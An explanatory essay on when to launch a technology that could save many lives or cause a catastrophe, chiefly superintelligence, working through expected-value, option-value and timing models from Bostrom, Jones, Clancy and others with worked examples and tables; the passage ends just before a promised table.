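# When to Launch a Technology That Might Save Many Lives or Cause a Catastrophe

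## The choice between launching now, later or never

Some technologies could save many lives but could also cause an irreversible catastrophe. Whoever controls such a technology has to decide whether and when to release it. Releasing it now means accepting its current risks. Waiting gives people time to make it safer, but in the meantime others will die of things it might have cured.

The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and to ethics, because the person who decides is rarely the only one at risk. Much of the recent argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Other technologies would raise the same choice, such as a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, or a live vaccine with a small chance of mutating and spreading.

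### Three options, two kinds of loss

"Launch" here means the step after which nobody can undo the catastrophic risk. The decision maker can launch now, later, or never.

Launching exposes everyone to a one-time risk of catastrophe at the same time, but without a launch, people whom the technology might have saved keep dying each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the present toll at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. The daily figure includes deaths that no technology would have prevented, so it is best read as an upper limit on the ordinary deaths caused by a day's delay. Bostrom also counts the chance that some other disaster, such as a war or an engineered plague, happens during the delay.

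The benefits are uncertain too. A launch that goes perfectly well might cure nearly everything, or might cure much less than its backers hoped.

Few people in the debate defend "never" in the strict sense. Those who seem to defend it often mean much later, under conditions nobody can yet meet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

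### Expected value on an island

The standard way to compare gambles is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

On an imaginary island, 1,000 people share a disease. Without treatment they will live 20 more years on average, or 20,000 years between them. There is a treatment, but it can only be given through the water supply, so either everyone gets it or no one does. If it works, people will live 60 more years on average from the day they take it, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it fails and kills everyone that day. The expected value of treating everyone today is 0.7 × 60,000, or 42,000 years of life, more than double the total without treatment.

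Nobody will live through that average, of course. The islanders get either 60,000 years or none.

Suppose the island's chemists could reduce the chance of failure to 10 per cent with five years of work. About 200 people die during those five years. The islanders live a combined total of roughly 4,500 years during the wait (800 people for five years, 200 for about half of that). The 800 survivors then take a gamble with an expected value of 0.9 × 48,000, or 43,200 years.

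| Option | Deaths while waiting | Chance of failure | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | no launch to wait for | none | 20,000 |
| Treat today | none | 30% | 42,000 |
| Treat in five years | about 200 | 10% | 47,700 |

Waiting is the better choice only because the chemists can lower the risk so much. If they reduced it only to 25 per cent, the total for waiting would drop to 40,500, and the islanders would do better to take the treatment today.

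The same calculation can include uncertainty about the benefit. Suppose a treatment that works has an even chance of giving people 60 years or only 25. A success then gives each person 42.5 years on average, and treating everyone today is worth 29,750 years, which is still better than doing nothing. If everyone knew that a success would give them only 25 years, the total would be 17,500, and they should leave the water untreated.

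### The terms

*Launch risk*, p, is the probability that launching causes the catastrophe. Its value for a launch today is p0, which is 30 per cent on the island. Models of the problem usually assume that each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction, g, of the remaining risk. If g is 10 per cent, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two.

*Background mortality*, m0, is the yearly death rate if nobody launches, and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m0 at 1 in 40. He subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a world life expectancy at birth of about 73, then rounds the difference to 40 years. Real death rates are low in youth and climb steeply with age, so a single constant rate describes a population better than it describes an individual.

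A *life-year* is one year of one person's life. A *quality-adjusted life-year* weights that year by how good it is. If a year in severe pain gets a weight of one half, two such years count the same as one healthy year. q0 and q1 are the weights before and after a successful launch, so a model can include the possibility that life would get better as well as longer.

*Discounting* means counting a later benefit for less only because it is later. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less it counts for each year of delay. At 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. People also have reason to prefer good things early because they may not live to see later ones. Bostrom leaves that reason out of ρ because his models already include the chance of dying and would otherwise count it twice.

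A choice is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or can undo it only at a heavy loss. The economist Robert Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. It can make only steel, so if demand for steel collapses, the owner cannot sell the plant for what it cost. Human extinction is the extreme case. Waiting is irreversible too, because the 200 islanders who die in the meantime cannot be brought back. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, notes that in cost-benefit analysis, benefits as well as costs can be irreversible.

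The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. The *impersonal view* also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. The two views differ enormously on how bad extinction would be. On the person-affecting view, the loss is the rest of some eight billion lives, most of which would end within the century anyway. The impersonal view adds the lives of every generation that would have followed.

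### Whether and when

Asking whether a launch is worth the risk means comparing it with never launching, which decision theorists call a go/no-go question. Choosing when to launch requires comparing launching today with launching at every later date, which nobody can do without knowing what would change in the meantime.

The island treatment easily passes the go/no-go test, as it would at any chance of failure below two thirds, but the islanders still shouldn't use it today. If the chance of failure were 80 per cent, they should refuse it today, but they might still be right to accept a better version in ten years. People can easily confuse whether to launch a technology now with whether to launch it at all. They may treat proof that launching is better than never launching as a reason to hurry, or proof that the technology is too dangerous now as a reason to give it up for good.

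Pindyck gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected revenue from a factory built today is worth $1,100, for an expected profit of $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should build whenever the expected profit is above zero.

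But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price goes up. If the price rises to $150, the plant will be worth $1,650, or $850 after the cost of building. The firm has a one-in-two chance of that, which is worth $425 on average. Since $425 a year from now is worth $386 today, waiting is worth $86 more than building now. If the firm had to choose between building today and never building, it should build today, but it would lose the $86 it gains from being able to wait.

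This argument favors waiting only in some cases. In the same example, if the plant cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more in missed sales by waiting than it would gain from learning about the price.

The factory and the island give different reasons to wait. The factory's prospects don't improve on average over the year, since the expected price next year is still $100. The firm gains by waiting only because it learns something and can back out. Anthony Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this is true of the whole class of investment models, where the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. On the island, nobody learns anything, but the treatment gets safer on a schedule everyone knows in advance. A real dangerous technology could offer both reasons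 to wait, and they call for different plans. One can set a launch date today if the risk falls on a known schedule, but not if the gain comes from learning, because the right date then depends on what is learned.

### Where the question came from

Economists studied irreversible choices well before anyone applied their work to superintelligence. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year developed the idea for environmental decisions. In Fisher's later restatement, a planner can develop a tract of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves the choice open until the planner knows more about what each use is worth. A planner who decides everything today, treating the uncertain future as if it were its average, will never overrate preservation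 and will often underrate it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, did this. He also proved that the environmental version and the factory version are mathematically equivalent.

In the last section of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considered whether to delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence. He based his argument on the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will probably have to face that risk at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people from other dangers, especially advanced nanotechnology used in war or terrorism. Humanity would therefore have to survive both risks if nanotechnology came first, but perhaps only one if superintelligence did. Bostrom concluded that the way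 to keep the overall risk lowest was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Those two phrases are in tension, and the paper doesn't say how much delay to accept for the sake of care. Another of Bostrom's papers from that year, *Astronomical waste*, argued that utilitarians who count future generations should put safety ahead of speed.

By 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his answer depended openly on whose lives count. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of one part of the book, faster progress in computer hardware is bad on the impersonal view because it probably makes the arrival of machine intelligence more dangerous. The person-affecting view favours speed, since people now alive may die this century and advanced technology might save them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once society has even a modest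 chance of greatly extending life by some other route, people who hold the person-affecting view have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should be careful about trading safety for speed.

In the 2026 working paper, Bostrom develops that case for speed into a series of models, all of which use the person-affecting view. The first is a go/no-go comparison. If success stretched the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, a launch risk of up to about 97 per cent would still raise average life expectancy. Later models add the choice of when to launch. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event. He grants that a real one might be a long run of partial releases, but expects the same considerations to apply.

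*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spread quickly. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted its abstract, and Import AI (2026), a widely read newsletter on AI research, summarised it. Readers who saw only these accounts could easily miss how much Bostrom had left out. In a note above the forum version, he advises against fixating on the specific numbers and says that judging which timeline is best overall would require weighing important factors the paper doesn't cover. In a central sentence, one version of the paper calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the other calls this only "plausible".

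Bostrom's abstract opens with two competing analogies for the choice, which have shaped much of the discussion since. Critics of AI development, including the writers Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy in a 2023 magazine article, had compared it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline without losing anything. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who will die of the disease without the operation.

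## How large a risk the benefits could justify

Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent is based only on life expectancy and compares launching today with never launching. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The go/no-go rule

If people die at a constant yearly rate m, they live another 1/m years on average, so a death rate of 1 in 40 means 40 more years. With each year weighted by its quality, a person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years if nobody ever launches, and q1/m1 after a successful launch. If the launch fails, everyone dies that day and gets nothing. Success has probability 1 − p, so launching is the better bet when

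(1 − p) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

Solving for p gives Bostrom's rule:

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life is equally good with or without the technology, the acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the two life expectancies. The 40 years expected without the technology are just under 3 per cent of the 1,400 expected if it succeeds, so the benefits could justify any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom also considers a case in which success brings only 60 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be untreatable. Forty years is two thirds of 60, so the cut-off drops to 33 per cent.

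| Average remaining life after success | Cut-off, same quality of life | Cut-off, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed benefit. Two people could agree on the decision rule and on a 50 per cent chance that a launch kills everyone, but still reach opposite answers because one expects 60 years of life from success and the other expects 1,400.

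The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year, mostly from external causes. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's rate at about 0.07 per cent permanently, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Either end of the range gives a cut-off of 97 or 98 per cent. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

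That is fair as far as the death rate goes. The bolder assumption is that ageing stops at all, for everyone now alive, on the day of the launch. If people went on dying at today's rate for 20 years before the medicine arrived, the cut-off would still be about 95 per cent. It also stays high for someone who seriously doubts the medicine. Giving the 1,400 years a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expecting 60, produces an average of 194 years and a cut-off of 79 per cent, though 140 of those 194 years come from the outcome that person thinks unlikely.

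Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with the wrong goals, would kill everyone. The tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be even higher than the tolerable chance that everyone dies.

The quality weights also deserve some suspicion. In his later models, Bostrom mostly assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. But he also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. A patient who would give up a full month values a year in their current health at eleven twelfths of a year in excellent health. Using that ratio instead of one half lowers the cut-off for the 60-year case from 67 per cent to 39 per cent. Bostrom has more than good health in mind, but nobody has measured how much the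 other improvements would be worth.

### Risk aversion over lifespan

The rule treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Few people seem to value their lives that way. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them on the spot, and that many would still refuse if $10,000 were added to the offer.

Economists usually describe such reluctance with a utility function, a curve that converts an amount of something into how much it is worth to a person. Bostrom's main choice is power utility:

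u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the remaining length of life and γ (gamma) is the curvature. When γ = 0, every year counts the same. The higher γ is, the less each extra year adds to a life that is already long. For the choice between 40 years and 1,400, the cut-off becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ).

| Curvature γ | Cut-off if success brings 1,400 years | Cut-off if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
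| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 0.26 (Bostrom's middle value) | 93% | 26% |
| 0.35 (Bostrom's high value) | 90% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% |
| 1 or more | no risk passes | no risk passes |

At Bostrom's middle value of γ, risk aversion lowers the 97 per cent cut-off by only about four percentage points. The cut-off falls steeply as γ approaches 1 and reaches zero at 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm. The utility of zero remaining years is then minus infinity, so any chance of immediate death, even one in a billion, outweighs every possible benefit.

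A person with such preferences could never accept an anaesthetic, and nobody lives like that. The absurdity comes partly from counting only the years still to come, which makes death today equivalent to never having lived. The starting point of the scale matters as much as its curvature. If a 33-year-old applies the curve to her whole life instead, the possible outcomes are 33, 73 or 1,433 years. Her highest acceptable risk of death is then about 79 per cent with a logarithmic curve and about 44 per cent with a curvature of 2.

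In Bostrom's own tables, the curvature applies to *discounted* quality-adjusted years, and the discounting lowers the acceptable risk more than the risk aversion does. For someone who cares as much about a year of life in the thirtieth century as about next year, the go/no-go cut-off is 97 per cent. Discounting at 3 per cent a year lowers it to 44 per cent before any risk aversion is applied, because an average life of 1,400 years then counts for only 33 years, and one of 40 years counts for 18. Making life after launch twice as good raises the cut-off to 72 per cent, and a curvature of 0.26 lowers it again to 61. Even the lowest of these cut-offs is an enormous risk.

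### Can the estimates stretch to 1,400 years?

The γ of 0.26 comes from health economics, where researchers fit curves to people's judgements about longer and shorter lives in various states of health. Bostrom cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), who estimated both power and exponential curves, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), who found that a power curve predicted best overall. Estimates of the exponent, 1 − γ, are typically between 0.65 and 0.85, so γ is typically between 0.15 and 0.35.

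Health economists want such numbers to compare treatments, which add years or decades to a life. No one has experience choosing between lifespans of several centuries. Applying a power curve to such lifespans requires a strong assumption, that going from 700 years to 1,400 matters to people in the same way as going from 20 to 40.

Unlike Bostrom's power curve, an exponential curve flattens out, so that beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. If the two are set to have the same relative risk aversion at 20 years of life, a span people can judge, they look much alike over ordinary lifespans. But at 1,400 undiscounted years, the power curve gives a cut-off of 93 per cent and the exponential curve gives 59 per cent. Evidence about ordinary lives can't settle which curve to use, because the two diverge only at far longer lifespans.

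Discounting mostly closes the gap. At Bostrom's 3 per cent discount rate and with quality of life doubled, a successful launch is worth about 65 discounted years, which is not far from a human lifespan, and the two curves give 61 and 63 per cent. The health-economics estimates can therefore support the discounted calculation reasonably well, but not the 93 per cent figure.

### Extinction risk and economic growth

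In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighed the risk against gains in income. He imagined a powerful AI that makes everyone 10 per cent richer each year it runs but also brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year, and asked when society should switch it off.

Jones compares the value of a year of life with a year of spending. Estimates of what Americans will pay for safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money is less useful to them. They should stop using the technology when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe, which here is ten.

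How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Jones also calls this γ, but it is a different quantity from Bostrom's γ. Macroeconomists commonly set Jones's γ at 1 or higher. At 1, the multiple climbs so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. At 2, society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a risk of 4 per cent. At 3, the risk is 2 per cent.

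If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the target multiple is five. Americans are already past that, so they should switch the AI off at once for all three curvatures. Jones says he made up both yearly risks.

A second model doesn't require a guess at the yearly risk. Adopting AI now carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone, but raises consumption growth from 2 per cent a year to 10. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, both in this case and in an extreme one where consumption becomes infinite overnight. He then repeats both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5.

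| Curvature over consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the tolerable risk, because utility has a ceiling when curvature is above 1 and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer life raises the tolerable risk more. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk are "in the same units", so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other without being reduced by the diminishing value of extra consumption.

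Jones's results are more closely linked to Bostrom's rule than the different set-ups suggest. Jones in effect discounts at 1 per cent a year. Adding that to the death rates gives 2 per cent without AI and 1.5 per cent with it, and 1 − 1.5/2 is 25 per cent. That 25 per cent is nearly all of the tolerable risk in the lower rows of the "death rate halved" columns, and money accounts for the remaining few points. The same calculation with Bostrom's death rates gives 69 per cent. Like Bostrom, Jones counts an added year at full value apart from discounting, with no risk aversion over lifespan itself, so his results don't independently confirm that people should accept large risks for longer lives.

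Jones's social planner, unlike Bostrom's, counts people not yet born. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption alone falls to 3 per cent or less at curvatures of 2 and 3, because the future that could be lost carries more weight. When AI also halves mortality, the tolerable risk rises to 91 per cent. Some of that increase comes from the population growing faster for ever, which Jones acknowledges as a concern. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

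In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) wonders whether technology entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people, which would put them in the top row. The slides also give a cut-off of 2 per cent or less for curvatures of 2 and 3, whereas the paper reports 4.9 per cent for a curvature of 2.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

Even if the benefits justify a risk, reducing that risk can still be worth a lot. Someone who would accept a 25 per cent chance of death for a cure should still pay a great deal to reduce that chance to 24 per cent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk.

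American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones's baseline case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Half of that risk could in principle be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even though spending reduces the risk so inefficiently, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

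None of this gives weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present population nearly doubles the figure, to 29.5 per cent.

The inputs are guesses again, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the right amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the danger was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on safety work being effective, and the simulations assume a range for that without evidence. As a rough comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a Covid-19 mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent, though he doubts that anyone would call that response optimal.

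### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a related question about science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). Faster research makes people healthier and richer, but it also brings forward the day when a terrorist group, or one person, could design a pandemic virus. Clancy compared the past gains from science with forecasts of this new danger, so his estimate of the benefits is based on a track record, unlike the figure of 1,400 years.

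In Clancy's model, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms if the added death rate is below about 0.15 per cent a year and nothing threatens civilisation itself. For a world of eight billion, that rate means some 12 million extra deaths annually.

He took the forecasts from a tournament of 170 people. About half were specialists in the relevant risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests. They argued over several rounds, typically for dozens of hours, and still disagreed. The median specialist gave a 10.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent.

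Clancy converted the answers into yearly risks. The specialists' figure for added mortality was about 20 times the superforecasters', but he judges the tournament's forecasts to be well below the break-even point, so the two groups' disagreement about ordinary deaths doesn't affect the decision.

Once extinction is included, the conclusion depends on whose forecast is right. The specialists' estimate of extinction risk was about 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. If the specialists are right, then in one version of the model, anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who puts an extremely high value on that future should oppose speeding it up.

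The two groups disagreed most on the most important estimate. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record is a reason to take them seriously, but it covers only questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, and extinction by 2100 isn't one of those.

### Would people take the gamble?

All these calculations derive a tolerable risk from assumptions about what people value. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that real people don't have these values. He suggests that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent.

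A defender of the models could reply that people are confused about what they really want, and would accept the gamble if they thought it through. Haggstrom expects that reply and calls it paternalism. He isn't against paternalism in every form, but he rejects a form that gives people very long lives at the price of a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. (He also thinks that such a launch would need people's informed consent, which is a separate question from whether it would be good for them.)

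Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy, under the stated assumptions, at risks of up to 97 per cent. It was never meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable. The model ignores risk aversion and how gains and losses are distributed, including whether a 97 per cent risk of death for everyone is equivalent to certain death for 97 per cent of people.

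That is a sound defence of the 97 per cent figure, but it doesn't settle Haggstrom's complaint, because the paper's abstract goes beyond life expectancy. According to the abstract, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" in models that include risk aversion. This claim is about what people have reason to choose, and it depends on the curvature being roughly right.

Haggstrom is guessing how people would respond, without survey data. He is probably right that they would be startled and refuse, but their refusal would be hard to interpret. Bostrom points out that stated preferences can depart from self-interest for many reasons. For example, people may doubt that the long life would ever arrive, or want to give a respectable answer. They may also care about future generations, as Haggstrom says he does. Someone could refuse to gamble with the whole human race but accept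 the same odds if only her own life were at stake.

A simpler question would avoid some of these problems: what chance of dying today would you accept, for yourself only, to double the years you have left? Under power utility, the answer determines the acceptable risk for any other gain in years. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is just over five doublings. A curvature of 0.26 implies that a person would accept a 40 per cent chance of death for one doubling. Someone who would accept at most 10 per cent for one doubling should accept up to about 42 per cent for the 1,400 years, and someone who would accept at most 1 per cent should accept up to about 5 per cent.

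## How long to wait when delay costs lives

If people can launch later, the acceptable risk falls below the 97 per cent cut-off, usually far below it, because launching today also has to be better than launching after another year of safety work.

### What one more year is worth

In Bostrom's timing model, two things change while people wait. They go on dying at the yearly rate m0, so the share still alive after t years is e^(−m0·t). Meanwhile safety work shrinks the launch risk from p0 to p0·e^(−r·t), where r is the rate of safety progress in continuous time. If the launch comes at time t, a person can expect this many more years of life:

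E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × 1/m1

The first part is the number of years people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m1 years that follow a success.

The best date is the one at which E(t) stops rising. Calculus finds it exactly, but comparing a launch now with a launch a year from now gives the same rule. Call the current risk p. During the year a fraction m0 of people die, and each of them loses what a launch would have given them, which is (1 − p)/m1 years on average. In return, the chance of success rises by about p × r, and each unit of that chance is worth 1/m1 years. People also live through the year itself, which counts as one year. Multiplying everything by m1 gives the rule. Keep waiting as long as

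p × r > m0 × (1 − p) − m1

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have been saved by a launch, minus a small amount for the year of ordinary life that people have while they wait.

The factor 1 − p is easy to overlook. If a launch would probably kill everyone, people who die waiting for it don't lose much, so waiting is cheap. As the risk falls, each of those deaths costs more. Each year of work also removes less, since it takes a fixed fraction of a smaller number. Eventually the two sides are equal, at a risk of

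p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already at or below p*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise the wait is however long the risk takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The starting risk, p0, affects the length of the wait but doesn't appear in p*, so people who start at 99 per cent wait longer than people who start at 50 per cent but launch at the same risk. Redoing the calculation halfway through the wait doesn't postpone the launch, because by then the risk has fallen as planned.

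If safety work makes no progress, r is zero and p* becomes 1 − m1/m0, which is the same 97 per cent cut-off as before. Binder (2021) had earlier derived a similar rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, using the yearly risk of human extinction instead of individual deaths.

### Starting from a risk of 50 per cent

Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400.

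| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If work reduces the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, the first year removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while the deaths in that year do as much harm as 1.2 points of added risk. After 9.4 years both figures are just under 2 points, and waiting longer would do more harm than good.

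Very slow and very fast progress on safety both lead to early launches, as Bostrom observes, but the risk at launch is very different. If progress is 1 per cent a year, people launch today at a risk of 50 per cent, because waiting would hardly make them safer. They launch within two years at a risk of 1 per cent if progress is 90 per cent a year, because by then the safety work is nearly done. The waits are longest at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish quickly. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the longest wait at any rate of progress is about 9.6 years.

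Worse starting risks give longer waits. At 10 per cent progress, a launch that would almost certainly fail today (99 per cent) should wait 15.9 years, and at 1 per cent progress it should wait 35.5. (One cell in Bostrom's published table looks like a copying slip. It gives 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk at 1 per cent progress, the same as for an 80 per cent risk. The formula gives 31.4.)

Ten more years of work would reduce the risk of killing everyone from 19 per cent to about 7 per cent, but too many people would die in those years to justify the wait. The next table follows the 10 per cent case through different launch dates.

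| Launch after | Risk at launch | People still alive | Chance of reaching the long life | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 64% | 910 |
| 15 years | 10% | 69% | 62% | 876 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 57% | 813 |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 46% | 668 |

The last column hardly changes around the best date. Launching after 5 or 15 years instead of 9.4 lowers the expected years by only about 4 per cent, and even waiting 27 years is better than launching today. So even someone who accepts every assumption behind the 9.4-year figure shouldn't put much weight on its exact value. In this example, waiting at all matters much more than choosing the exact date.

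### Discounting and better lives

The model can also include a discount rate, ρ, and a difference in quality of life. Bostrom's formula for the launch threshold then looks complicated, but it can be rearranged into two familiar pieces:

p* = (the go/no-go cut-off) × (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

The fraction lowers the cut-off to allow for the option of launching later. Without discounting and at 10 per cent progress, the fraction is 0.19, which lowers the cut-off from 97 per cent to roughly 19 per cent.

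| Assumptions (start at 50%, progress of 10% a year) | Go/no-go cut-off | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, success brings 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| No discounting, success brings only 60 years | 33% | 6% | 19.5 years |
| 3% discounting, 1,400 years | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, an infinite prize | 100% | 34% | 3.6 years |

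Discounting lengthens the wait in the third row because it takes much more value from the distant centuries people could gain than from the near years they could lose. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. At 1 per cent progress, someone who doesn't discount should launch at once, but someone with a 3 per cent discount rate should wait 29 years.

Some of the waits in Bostrom's discounted tables are absurdly long. For a starting risk of 99 per cent and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, the wait is 825 years. At a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about nine of the people alive today would live to see the launch. Because the model counts only the interests of people alive today, waiting that long is effectively the same as never launching.

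Better lives after a launch shorten the wait, because each year of delay is spent in the worse condition. They can also make a higher discount rate shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. At 10 per cent progress, if life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, since impatient people dislike postponing the improvement. At 1 per cent progress and a starting risk of 80 per cent, the same increase lengthens the wait from about 22 years to 31, even if life becomes twice as good.

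The last row of the table is the most useful one for judging arguments that begin with an enormous benefit. However good the prize, the go/no-go cut-off can't go above 100 per cent, so the launch threshold can't go above

(m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

which is about 34 per cent here. Above that risk, people should wait even for an infinite prize. The size of the prize drops out because a failed launch forfeits the same prize as dying during the wait. All that remains is to maximise the chance of getting it, with some allowance for impatience. If a year of work does more for that chance than the year's deaths and discounting take away, waiting is right. Someone who argues for launching immediately at a risk of 50 per cent therefore has to claim that safety work is slow. Describing a more wonderful future doesn't help.

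Risk aversion over lifespan lengthens the wait, while a higher quality of life shortens it. If Bostrom assumes 3 per cent discounting and life twice as good, adding his middle value for risk aversion raises the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, with a risk of catastrophe at launch of about 21 per cent.

### A death rate that is too high

Bostrom chose his constant death rate, 2.5 per cent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.76 per cent, which is less than a third of his figure.

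The two rates differ because most people now alive are not old, and most of them will die decades from now. A constant rate puts too many of their deaths in the near future. It implies that 21 per cent of everyone alive, or 1.7 billion people, would die during the 9.4-year wait in the main example. At 0.76 per cent a year, about 7 per cent, or 560 million, would die.

This matters a great deal for timing, though not for the go/no-go rule without discounting, which depends only on the average length of life. Waiting does harm only through the deaths that happen during the wait, so the stopping rule uses the death rate at the moment of decision, which today is the lower one. With a death rate of 0.76 per cent instead of 2.5, and progress of 10 per cent a year, the highest risk at which launching today is best falls from about 19 per cent to about 6.

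The 6 per cent figure and the next table come from putting other death rates into Bostrom's stopping rule, and neither is in Bostrom's paper.

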